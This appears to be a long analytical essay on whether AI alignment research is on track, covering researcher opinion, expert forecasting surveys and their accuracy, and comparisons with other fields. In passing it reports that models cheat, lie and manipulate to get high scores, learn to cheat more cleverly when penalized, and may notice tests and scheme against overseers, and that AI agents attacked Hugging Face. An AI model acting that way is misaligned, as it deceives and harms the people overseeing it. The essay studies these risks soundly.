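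According to Paul Christiano and Wiblin, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano described the available fixes as "promising but partial". In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

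Christiano could still think that at least one of the approaches will probably work. If there were three, each with an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if all three depend on people being able to recognize bad behavior, they may fail together, and that chance could be as low as 40%.

### Whether past success predicts future success

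The optimists and pessimists mostly agree about today's models. Hubinger calls them fairly well aligned, and Leike admits that the hardest part hasn't started. The two groups disagree about what the record so far implies about more capable systems.

Garriga-Alonso's argument that developers can learn from failures depends on developers noticing them. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, and in each round of testing developers fix half of the ones they can see. If they can see all of them, about three are left after five rounds. If 20 are invisible, about 22 are left after five rounds and at least 20 after fifty. Test results improve every round in both cases, and developers can't tell which case they are in.

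This is why the dispute over monitoring matters. Garriga-Alonso is probably right about failures that people can detect, and the history of chatbots supports him, but Pachocki's account is evidence that the share they can't detect is growing. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in Transformer that a chatbot's good behavior is very little evidence of how a much more capable system would behave when working independently.

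Leike's plan to have AI do alignment research has the same difficulty, because people would have to trust that AI, which may require solving part of the problem they wanted it to solve. Hubinger supports the plan anyway but thinks people should keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because a lab in a race might not give the AI enough time to finish the research.

Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Leike made these statements before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pachocki and Christiano spoke afterwards and used the attack as evidence. Some of the apparent split may exist only because some people spoke in January and others in November, and the optimists may have changed their minds since. But the disagreement is older than the attack, because Hubinger's essay is from November 2025.

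### Keeping pace

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March essay by a researcher who works on alignment, argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true:

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Damage per failure | Total damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 1,000 | 1% | $100 | $1,000 |
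| Newer model | 10,000 | 0.2% | $500 | $10,000 |

The newer model is five times as reliable but does ten times as much damage, because people give it more work and more important work. A researcher would say alignment is going well if they looked at the failure rate, but falling behind if they looked at total damage. The failure rate would have to fall to 0.02% to keep total damage at $1,000.

The March essay also conflicts with Hubinger's on a matter of fact. Hubinger wrote that people can still understand what models are doing by reviewing it directly. The March essay says the field has arguably passed the point where human supervision alone could make systems safe. It describes the continued improvement in alignment despite this as very good news, and attributes it to using models to monitor other models. This works because the models don't show much sign of scheming or of covering for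 each other. If that changed, according to the essay, researchers would find it hard even to measure alignment.

Whether the field keeps pace depends on politics and investment as well as researchers' ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the risk varies a lot with how hard people try, and that political will and serious investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Someone with views like these could change their answer about whether alignment research is on track because of a new law, even without any new research results.

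By September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were also saying that safety might not be keeping up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing frontier AI when safeguards can't keep pace. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment and testing could reduce the risk substantially. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had warned in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them.

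### Why public statements are not a sample

Nobody chose these people as a representative sample, so counting them can't show that the field is divided or that opinion has turned against the optimists. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple made news because they had changed their minds, and a researcher who thought the same in 2026 as in 2024 would not have been news. The pessimists became prominent partly because their warnings were frightening and came from inside the companies.

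Reports on staff opinion have the same weakness. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, researchers from several labs responded, and Singh reports that most of them agreed with Coxon's concerns. Singh doesn't say how many, and those who responded chose to join an argument that Mother Jones describes as viral. Other employees may have kept quiet, either because they thought Coxon was exaggerating and didn't want to look callous or because they agreed and wanted to protect their jobs, and nobody knows which group was larger.

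In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that describes "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The share of employees who signed is unknown because we don't know how many had the chance. It would be 23% if 5,000 did and 8% if 15,000 did. The petition also didn't record how many employees disagreed. Some signatories may not think alignment is behind, since the petition calls only for the US government to support tools for slowing down if necessary. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps people recognize that AI developers may need to coordinate.

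Some of the speakers also have a stake in the answer. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely. That could make him more likely to expect failure, though he presumably chose the work because he already expected it. Leike and Pachocki help run the research they are judging.

The survey evidence from late 2026 doesn't show whether safety specialists think alignment research is on track. Playtech reports that in the October Cybernews poll, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow frontier AI development, another 15.7% wanted to pause it, and 25.5% preferred the current pace. Asked for the greatest AI danger of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misalignment and 37.9% chose misuse by people. None of the reported questions was about progress on alignment, and only some of the respondents work on it. IST's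 *Safety Takes a Back Seat* found little confidence in current or proposed measures to constrain AI, but its survey was about national security, not alignment research.

A survey team could easily ask specialists directly how likely it is that people will have a reliable way to check whether a superhuman system is aligned before anyone builds one. Asking the same people again every six months would show whether they think alignment research is catching up with AI capabilities.

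## How wording changes the answers and how past forecasts have fared

In 2023, published researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

Some of the researchers' shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and their record is mixed. Robots and game-playing systems progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while AI reached the top level in mathematics decades earlier than they had forecast.

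### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues found a large gap between the two even-odds dates in every round:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap can look even bigger when people are asked for probabilities. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some people how likely it was that machines would reach these milestones within 20 years. The median answer was 10% for being able to do every task and 0.01% for being able to do every occupation, a thousandfold difference.

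Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Omitting that assumption could add a few years to a forecast, but it would add 69 years only if people expected a catastrophic setback.

The questions that came before the one about occupations are a more likely cause. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached "all occupations". In 2023 respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, so many may have pictured work like their own.

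Grace and colleagues also made an indirect forecast. They asked respondents how far their research area had moved toward human-level performance while they worked in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the direct forecast for tasks (24 years) than the one for occupations (93 years). This somewhat supports the earlier date, though one area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

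### Years and probabilities

In the 2023 survey, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast time until AI could do every task, from 17 years to 34. The inconsistency is clearer in the 2016 answers. People asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave a median of 40, but people asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues write that earlier research doesn't clearly show which version is more accurate, so they average the two. The widely quoted 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

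The effect varies by task. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, compared the two versions for ten of the narrower tasks in the 2016 survey. Giving people years produced a later forecast for five tasks, the same one for three and an earlier one for two.

Trends are more reliable than single dates because AI Impacts repeats the same wording in each survey. Among respondents who were given probabilities, the forecast for when machines could do every task moved about 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17 years. So it's reasonable to believe that researchers came to expect such machines sooner, even though the forecast date of 2047 deserves little confidence.

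### Very small probabilities

The most extreme framing effect is on estimates of extinction risk. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. That is almost a millionfold, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. One version gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

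If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% median for an extinction-level outcome would mean very little. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, so it's hard to see how they would get to 5. Grace also points out that many respondents gave much higher answers, and that it would be strange if people who said 50% meant something tiny. Grace adds that only one study has found the effect, and that the answers people give after reading about lightning may be no more reliable than their usual ones.

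This deals well with the idea that people round up tiny numbers, but the examples may affect answers in another way. People with no firm view may choose a number that looks reasonable next to what they are shown. For example, 5 looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, while 1 in 1,000 looks large after a list of freak accidents. Neither answer would then be a real estimate, because they wouldn't have one.

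Grace's last argument is that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines don't give lower probabilities, although they have presumably come across more examples of rare events. But they may have thought a lot about these machines because they were already worried.

Researchers' median answer was higher for the extinction question that names loss of control, so wording can shift their answers too, though by far less than a millionfold. It seems safest to read 5% as "unlikely, but not negligible".

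### The 2016 forecasts after six years

In 2016, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Rethink Priorities checked the median forecasts against public results in February 2023. It judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. The total was nearly right, but researchers made errors in both directions:

| Task | Even odds, in years from 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
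| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 5 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.5 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10 | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | Yes |
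| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 | Yes |

Angry Birds was the worst of the early forecasts, since the median respondent gave it a 90% chance within six years.

Rethink Priorities concludes that the researchers' forecasts were fairly accurate. It measured them with a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if their forecasts had placed every event one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if they had placed every event one and a half times as close.

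That seems a little generous. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of individual tasks therefore barely improved their score, although the method rounded their forecasts down, which probably made their score slightly worse.

The scoring also involved judgment calls. An AI system had beaten most professional StarCraft players but not clearly the best, and Rethink Priorities first counted the task as done, then reversed that decision. Revising the decisions on that task and one other moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

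Later surveys give no more reason to trust the forecasts. A commenter under the analysis called the 2022 forecasts "total garbage" because researchers had said AI was five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the date had moved later for 15.

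### Mathematics

Of the 32 tasks in 2016, the two that respondents put furthest away were both mathematical. These are the even-odds dates from 2016 and 2023:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | By 2033 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 |

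The 2016 dates come from respondents who were asked for a number of years, whose median answers were 35 years for the Putnam competition and 50 for publishable theorems. Combining the answers to both versions of the question gives slightly earlier dates. For 2023, VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists 22 years for theorems and 27 for a long-standing problem. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to manage 33 of the 39 tasks, including the Putnam competition, within ten years.

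By late 2026, AI systems had matched the best Putnam entrants, proved long-open theorems and solved a Millennium Prize problem. The task in the 2016 survey also required machines to choose which theorems to prove. But solving famous problems is harder than producing an ordinary publishable theorem, so it's fair to say that AI reached this milestone decades ahead of the forecasts.

Half of all events should happen before their even-odds date, so an early arrival doesn't by itself make a forecast bad. A better test is the probability that people gave for the time that actually passed. In 2016, the median answer for both mathematical tasks was a 5% chance within ten years. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and the two tasks draw on many of the same abilities, so they count as less than two independent misses. Even so, this is a serious error about the two tasks that researchers thought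 would take longest.

Experts on a panel set up to forecast AI progress also expected it to be slower. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 superforecasters and subject experts who took part made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, then tried to change each other's minds.

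Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 0.38% among superforecasters (95% interval 0.10–0.75%) and 3% among AI experts (0.49–10%). General existential-risk specialists gave 4.75%. These estimates should be lower than those in the AI Impacts surveys because the question left out disempowerment and anything after 2100. This difference in wording doesn't explain why the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', since both groups answered the same question.

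One way to choose between the groups is to compare their forecasts on questions that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

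The superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress than the experts, so perhaps their 0.38% is too low as well. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, for example. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

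The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose extinction estimate to trust. The test is limited because it mixes AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging AI. The institute can score more of the questions in 2030.

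The Forecasting Research Institute addressed the disagreement directly by gathering 22 people, some who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others who put it at 0.12%. They worked together to identify questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk. This requires each side to say what it expects to see in the meantime, though the long-term estimates still can't be checked.

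### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts come from computer science or the AI industry, and the rest are mostly economists and policy researchers, so the experts' answers aren't a substitute for a survey of AI researchers.

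The panel's main advantage is that it surveys the same people again, so a shift in their answers reflects changes of mind. A shift between two AI Impacts surveys can come from newcomers to the field. Panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts over nine months, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

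Some forecasts were nearly reached within weeks. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

The questions closest to safety came in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these chances of one caused by AI, depending on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

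| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

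Panelists thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. Panelists most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

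None of these figures estimates how likely alignment is to fail. For example, a cyberattack counts whether a criminal ordered it or an AI system launched it against its developers' wishes. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, but that is a forecast of what governments will do. When the institute launched the panel, it said it would later ask about AI safety and alignment.

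### An error in reporting the panel

The panel asked experts what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". Its first results wrongly presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. They expect 80% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 10% to say so if it wasn't. Their best forecast of the share who will say so is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. Reporting this as the probability of rapid progress would overstate their belief by 7 percentage points.

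The institute corrected the report's wording. It had asked about the panel's future opinion because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, while anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecast. That aim is sensible, but titotal argues that the survey should have asked for the probability as well. Some respondents misread the question, including at least one superforecaster who admitted it, and correcting the report can't fix their answers. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the institute says it doesn't change the main findings.

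In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the chance would reach 50% some years later.

### What the record implies for alignment

If machines become capable sooner than researchers expected, there is less time to solve alignment. A researcher in 2016 might have thought that alignment would take 25 years of work and that machines would take 45 years to outdo people at everything, leaving 20 years to spare. If machines take only 15 years, alignment will be ten years late, even if the 25-year estimate was exactly right. Some of the people who called alignment less valuable to work on "today" may have assumed they had more time than they did.

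The same record could be a reason for optimism, because researchers who underestimated how soon AI would master mathematics may also be overestimating the difficulty of alignment, especially if AI can do much of the research. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a system for correct proofs. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a system is aligned or only appears to be, and rewarding a system for appearing aligned could make the problem worse.

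The survey's statement that alignment is "harder" than other problems in AI can't be scored as a forecast because it has no date or agreed test. The closest evidence, which is mixed, is how well researchers ranked other tasks by difficulty. By February 2023, AI had done four of the eight tasks they had given at least even odds of being done by then, and six of the other 24. This suggests they had some sense of which tasks were easier, although the numbers are small. But they also ranked the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems last, and AI mastered both while expert forecasters still thought that kind of progress was years away.

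## What survey answers can show about a field's maturity

In a mature field, researchers share definitions, agree on how to measure success, build on each other's results, and judge the field's progress reliably. Surveys can show whether researchers share definitions and measures. They are weaker evidence of whether results build on each other, and a single survey can't show whether researchers judge progress reliably.

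Agreement among researchers is a poor measure of a field's maturity. Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics means a century after working out its equations, even though those equations predict experimental results extremely well.

### Four signs of maturity

The best-known account of how a science matures comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes spending a year among social scientists and being struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Kuhn doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers, but they rarely argued about such questions. He concluded that this was because natural scientists have *paradigms*, achievements that everyone in a field recognizes and that supply model problems and solutions for a time.

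If natural scientists have no firmer answers than other researchers to questions about their field's fundamentals, and just don't need to discuss them, a survey on those questions will reveal disagreements that rarely affect their work. It may be more useful to ask researchers about their practice, such as which solved problems they would give a new student to learn from.

Kuhn also warned that having a paradigm is "not quite a sufficient criterion" of maturity, because the competing schools in a young field each have something much like one. A survey that reaches only one school could therefore find near-total agreement in an immature field. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn saw this pattern of development only in the natural sciences. Alignment combines engineering with questions about what people value, so it may never resemble physics.

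| Sign of maturity | Can a survey measure it? | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared definitions | Directly, if people classify the same cases | How papers use the term |
| Agreed measures of success | Directly, though not whether the measures are any good | Whether test scores predict behavior in use |
| Results that build on each other | Indirectly, by asking whose results people rely on | Citations and repeated experiments |
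| Reliable judgment of progress | Not with a single survey | Earlier judgments compared with events |

To measure shared definitions, a survey team could show everyone the same ten records of AI behavior and ask which ones are cases of misalignment. Some agreement would happen by chance. If everyone calls half the records misaligned, two people choosing at random will agree on about five of the ten. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

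κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who agree on nine records out of ten score (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.8, which suggests they share a definition. If they agree on only six, they score 0.2. None of the large surveys of AI researchers has included such a test.

### A successful science with disputed foundations

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and got over 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, in which a particle's properties are unsettled until someone measures them. Another 17% chose interpretations in which the theory describes only what people know, and 15% chose many-worlds, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Only 24% thought their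 favorite was correct, while the others called it adequate or useful in some circumstances.

These disagreements haven't stopped physicists from building computer chips and medical scanners, because the interpretations broadly predict the same results and everyone does the same calculations. The disagreements also don't seem to be left over from an older generation, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) finds a range of views at every career stage in the *Nature* results.

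Even people who chose the same interpretation often meant different things by it. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% said that the wavefunction, the theory's mathematical description of an object, represents something real, and 63% said that it is only information about likely measurements. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013) had warned in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* that two people can tick the answer "local realism is untenable" and mean completely different things by each word.

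Some critics give little weight to the popularity of the Copenhagen interpretation. The philosopher Elise Crull suspects that physicists haven't reflected on it, and the physicist Robert Spekkens says many supporters accept its philosophy without examining it. There is some support for this view in the survey, where only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose it. If every physics course taught the Copenhagen interpretation as fact, support might rise to 90% without physicists learning anything new about the world.

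But the low support among specialists could also be a selection effect. Physicists who are content with the usual interpretation have little reason to study the alternatives, just as people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to become safety specialists.

### Agreement that depends on the guest list

Schlosshauer and colleagues surveyed 33 people at a conference in Traunkirchen, Austria, in July 2011. Less than two years later, Norsen and Nelson gave the same questionnaire to people at a conference in Bielefeld, Germany, and 76 of the roughly 100 attendees filled it in (*Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, 2013).

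| Answer | Traunkirchen, 2011 | Bielefeld, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorite interpretation: Copenhagen | 42% | 4% |
| Favorite interpretation: information-based | 24% | 5% |
| Favorite interpretation: de Broglie–Bohm | 0% | 63% |
| Quantum information is "a breath of fresh air" for the foundations | 76% | 15% |
| Violations of Bell's inequalities show that "unperformed measurements have no results" | 52% | 3% |

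Several organizers of the Bielefeld conference are prominent supporters of the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. Anton Zeilinger, who organized the Traunkirchen conference and helped write the questionnaire, is a leading supporter of an approach close to Copenhagen.

The last row of the table surprised Norsen and Nelson most. Bell's inequalities limit how closely measurements of distant particles can match if certain assumptions hold, and experiments break those limits. The two groups disagreed about which assumptions the proof needs, even though that is a question about a mathematical theorem. Specialists can apparently study a subject for decades and still disagree about something a proof ought to settle.

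Norsen and Nelson say the two polls show much more about how organizers chose their guests than about physicists in general. Treating the polls as a trend would imply that the Copenhagen interpretation nearly died out in 21 months. Norsen and Nelson also criticize Max Tegmark, who polled 48 people at a 1997 conference, found 17% support for many-worlds and announced a "rather striking shift in opinion". The same caution applies to surveys of safety specialists who attended a summit or read a particular forum.

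A much larger survey can have a milder form of this problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, which gave each respondent 50 compulsory questions and the choice of answering up to 50 more. Of everyone who saw the question about immortality, 43% would choose it, compared with 37% of those who saw the question among their compulsory 50. The philosophers who chose to answer extra questions differed from their colleagues, even though both groups had agreed to take the survey. People who never open a survey could easily differ by more.

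### What climate scientists agree on and what they doubt

Bray and von Storch (2016), in *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016*, invited 3,879 people and got 651 replies, a rate of about 17%. They call their sample a convenience sample, drawn from journals, research institutes and existing mailing lists. Respondents answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

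| Question | Low (1–3) | Middle (4) | High (5–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How convinced are you that humans are causing most recent or near-future climate change? | 6% | 7% | 87% |
| Do scientists know enough to reasonably estimate the effects of human greenhouse gases? | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Do they know enough to reasonably estimate the effects of turbulence? | 44% | 23% | 34% |
| How well can atmospheric models deal with clouds? | 55% | 25% | 20% |

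The contrast between the rows is better evidence of maturity than the 87% alone. People who were only repeating their profession's official position would have little reason to rate its models poorly. These respondents agreed on the main result and broadly agreed on where their tools are weak, which helps people decide what to study next.

Agreement on the human cause of climate change also seems to grow with experience. PBL's *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses* describes a 2012 survey of 1,868 scientists in which those with more peer-reviewed papers agreed more strongly. Perhaps they knew more, or perhaps scientists who share the majority view find it easier to publish. A poll can't show which explanation is right, but anyone who doubts the scientists' judgment can check temperature records and greenhouse gas measurements. Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific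 consensus*, quotes the climate writer Michael Tobis, who says the level of consensus depends on who counts as a scientist, what they are asked and how.

Surveys of alignment researchers have mostly asked about the field as a whole or about which areas deserve funding. A closer equivalent to the climate survey would ask how well current methods handle each part of the problem, such as getting a model to follow instructions, detecting deception, or predicting its behavior in situations unlike its training. If respondents agreed that the methods work well for following instructions but poorly for detecting deception, that would be a sign of maturity even if they were pessimistic overall.

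### Philosophers' view of their own progress

In the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. On what makes actions right, 37% accepted or leaned toward theories based on character, 32% toward duties and 31% toward consequences, with some choosing more than one. They were also divided over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly before the person chooses. Taking two boxes was favored by 39% and taking one by 31%.

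Yet 42% said there has been a lot of progress in philosophy, 47% said a little, and only 4% said none. Philosophers can reasonably count refuting a bad argument or finding a new option as progress, even if they remain as divided as before. So a field may lack an agreed way to settle its main questions even when its researchers say it is making progress. Alignment researchers could likewise be right that they have learned a lot in five years and still have no shared test of whether a system is safe.

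Bourget and Chalmers don't present the majority view among philosophers as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. They also found that among people who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions moved by less than 2 percentage points. In philosophy, such stability more likely means that nothing decisive turned up in eleven years than that the questions were settled. In a field with agreed tests, a strong result should move people with different views in the same direction. A survey team can detect this only by asking the same people before and after the result.

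### Why alignment researchers disagree

Two alignment researchers who give opposite answers may disagree about facts, forecasts or the meaning of "alignment". Experiments can help settle a factual disagreement, such as whether today's models ever hide their intentions from developers, but they can't settle one about meaning. A disagreement over forecasts, such as whether good behavior in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, may take years to resolve.

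Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describe three common meanings of "AI alignment":

| Name | What researchers want to align | When a system is misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | Behavior that developers can measure | It falls short of what people want it to do |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in real social settings | It creates or worsens harmful trends in society |
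| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | It pursues undesirable effects in the world |

Progress under one meaning can be a setback under another. Many researchers want chatbots to make fewer things up, partly because false answers spread misinformation. But a system that understands the world more accurately may also be better at noticing when it is being tested and at scheming against the people who oversee it. Jha and colleagues don't measure the size of this effect, but they suggest studying it experimentally. They also concede that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can help under several meanings.

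Suppose two survey respondents, Clara and David, agree on every fact and forecast. Both expect that by 2030 video recommendation systems will do exactly what their developers intend, which is to keep people watching. They also expect that these systems won't try to escape human control but will make people more hostile to each other. When asked whether alignment is on track, Clara says yes because she considers a system aligned if it does what its developers want, while David says no because he considers a system misaligned if it damages society. More evidence won't resolve their disagreement, since they already expect the same events.

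A survey can make a field look divided when it isn't if respondents define "alignment" differently. Suppose that 90% of researchers expect AI systems to be reliable by 2030, and 10% expect them to be good for society. If half the respondents think "alignment" means reliability and half think it means the effect on society, then 50% will say that alignment is on track (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%). That looks like an even split, although nine in ten researchers agree on each question. A survey team could check for this by giving random groups of respondents different definitions and comparing the results.

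Jha and colleagues argue that the disagreements are partly about facts, not only values. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other goals first must find one implausible. But a researcher could think a takeover plausible and still see no useful way to work on it yet. Some of the people who called Russell's problem important but not especially valuable to work on may have thought this. That would still be a judgment about what research can achieve, so the broader claim that facts are involved seems right.

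They also discuss the objection that their claims need numbers, such as survey results. They reply that researchers have to be clear about the concepts before they can measure anything. This is a good reason to write definitions first, but they have no figures for how many researchers use each meaning, which a short survey could provide.

Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers each mostly cite their own community. This is some evidence that each group builds mostly on its own results, which fits Kuhn's description of competing schools, though citations can't show whether the two groups' aims conflict.

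The example of quantum mechanics is only partly reassuring for alignment, because physicists with different interpretations mostly predict the same measurements. Alignment researchers who disagree about whether good behavior will carry over to more capable systems predict different behavior, and they would advise a company differently on whether to build such a system. Disagreements over what "alignment" means can also affect decisions. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between the word's meanings, and an auditor checking for demographic bias needs different methods from one checking whether a system can self-replicate.

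### Better questions

The best-known question about progress is the statement that AE Studio asked alignment researchers to rate in 2024:

> I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment.

Here is one way to rewrite it:

> On June 30, 2028, an outside auditor will give the same 1,000 software tasks to the most capable model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each offer to the public. Each task would take a skilled person a week. A model counts as failing a task if it takes an action that its written instructions forbid and does not report it. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of the three models will fail fewer than 10 tasks? You can also choose "I don't know enough to say". What is the main reason for your answer?

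Everyone who answers the new version uses the same definition and has the same systems and date in mind. An auditor would have to agree to run the test, which would cost money, but anyone could then score the answers. Past forecasts about AI have both overestimated and underestimated progress, so it would be useful to know whose judgment of it to trust.

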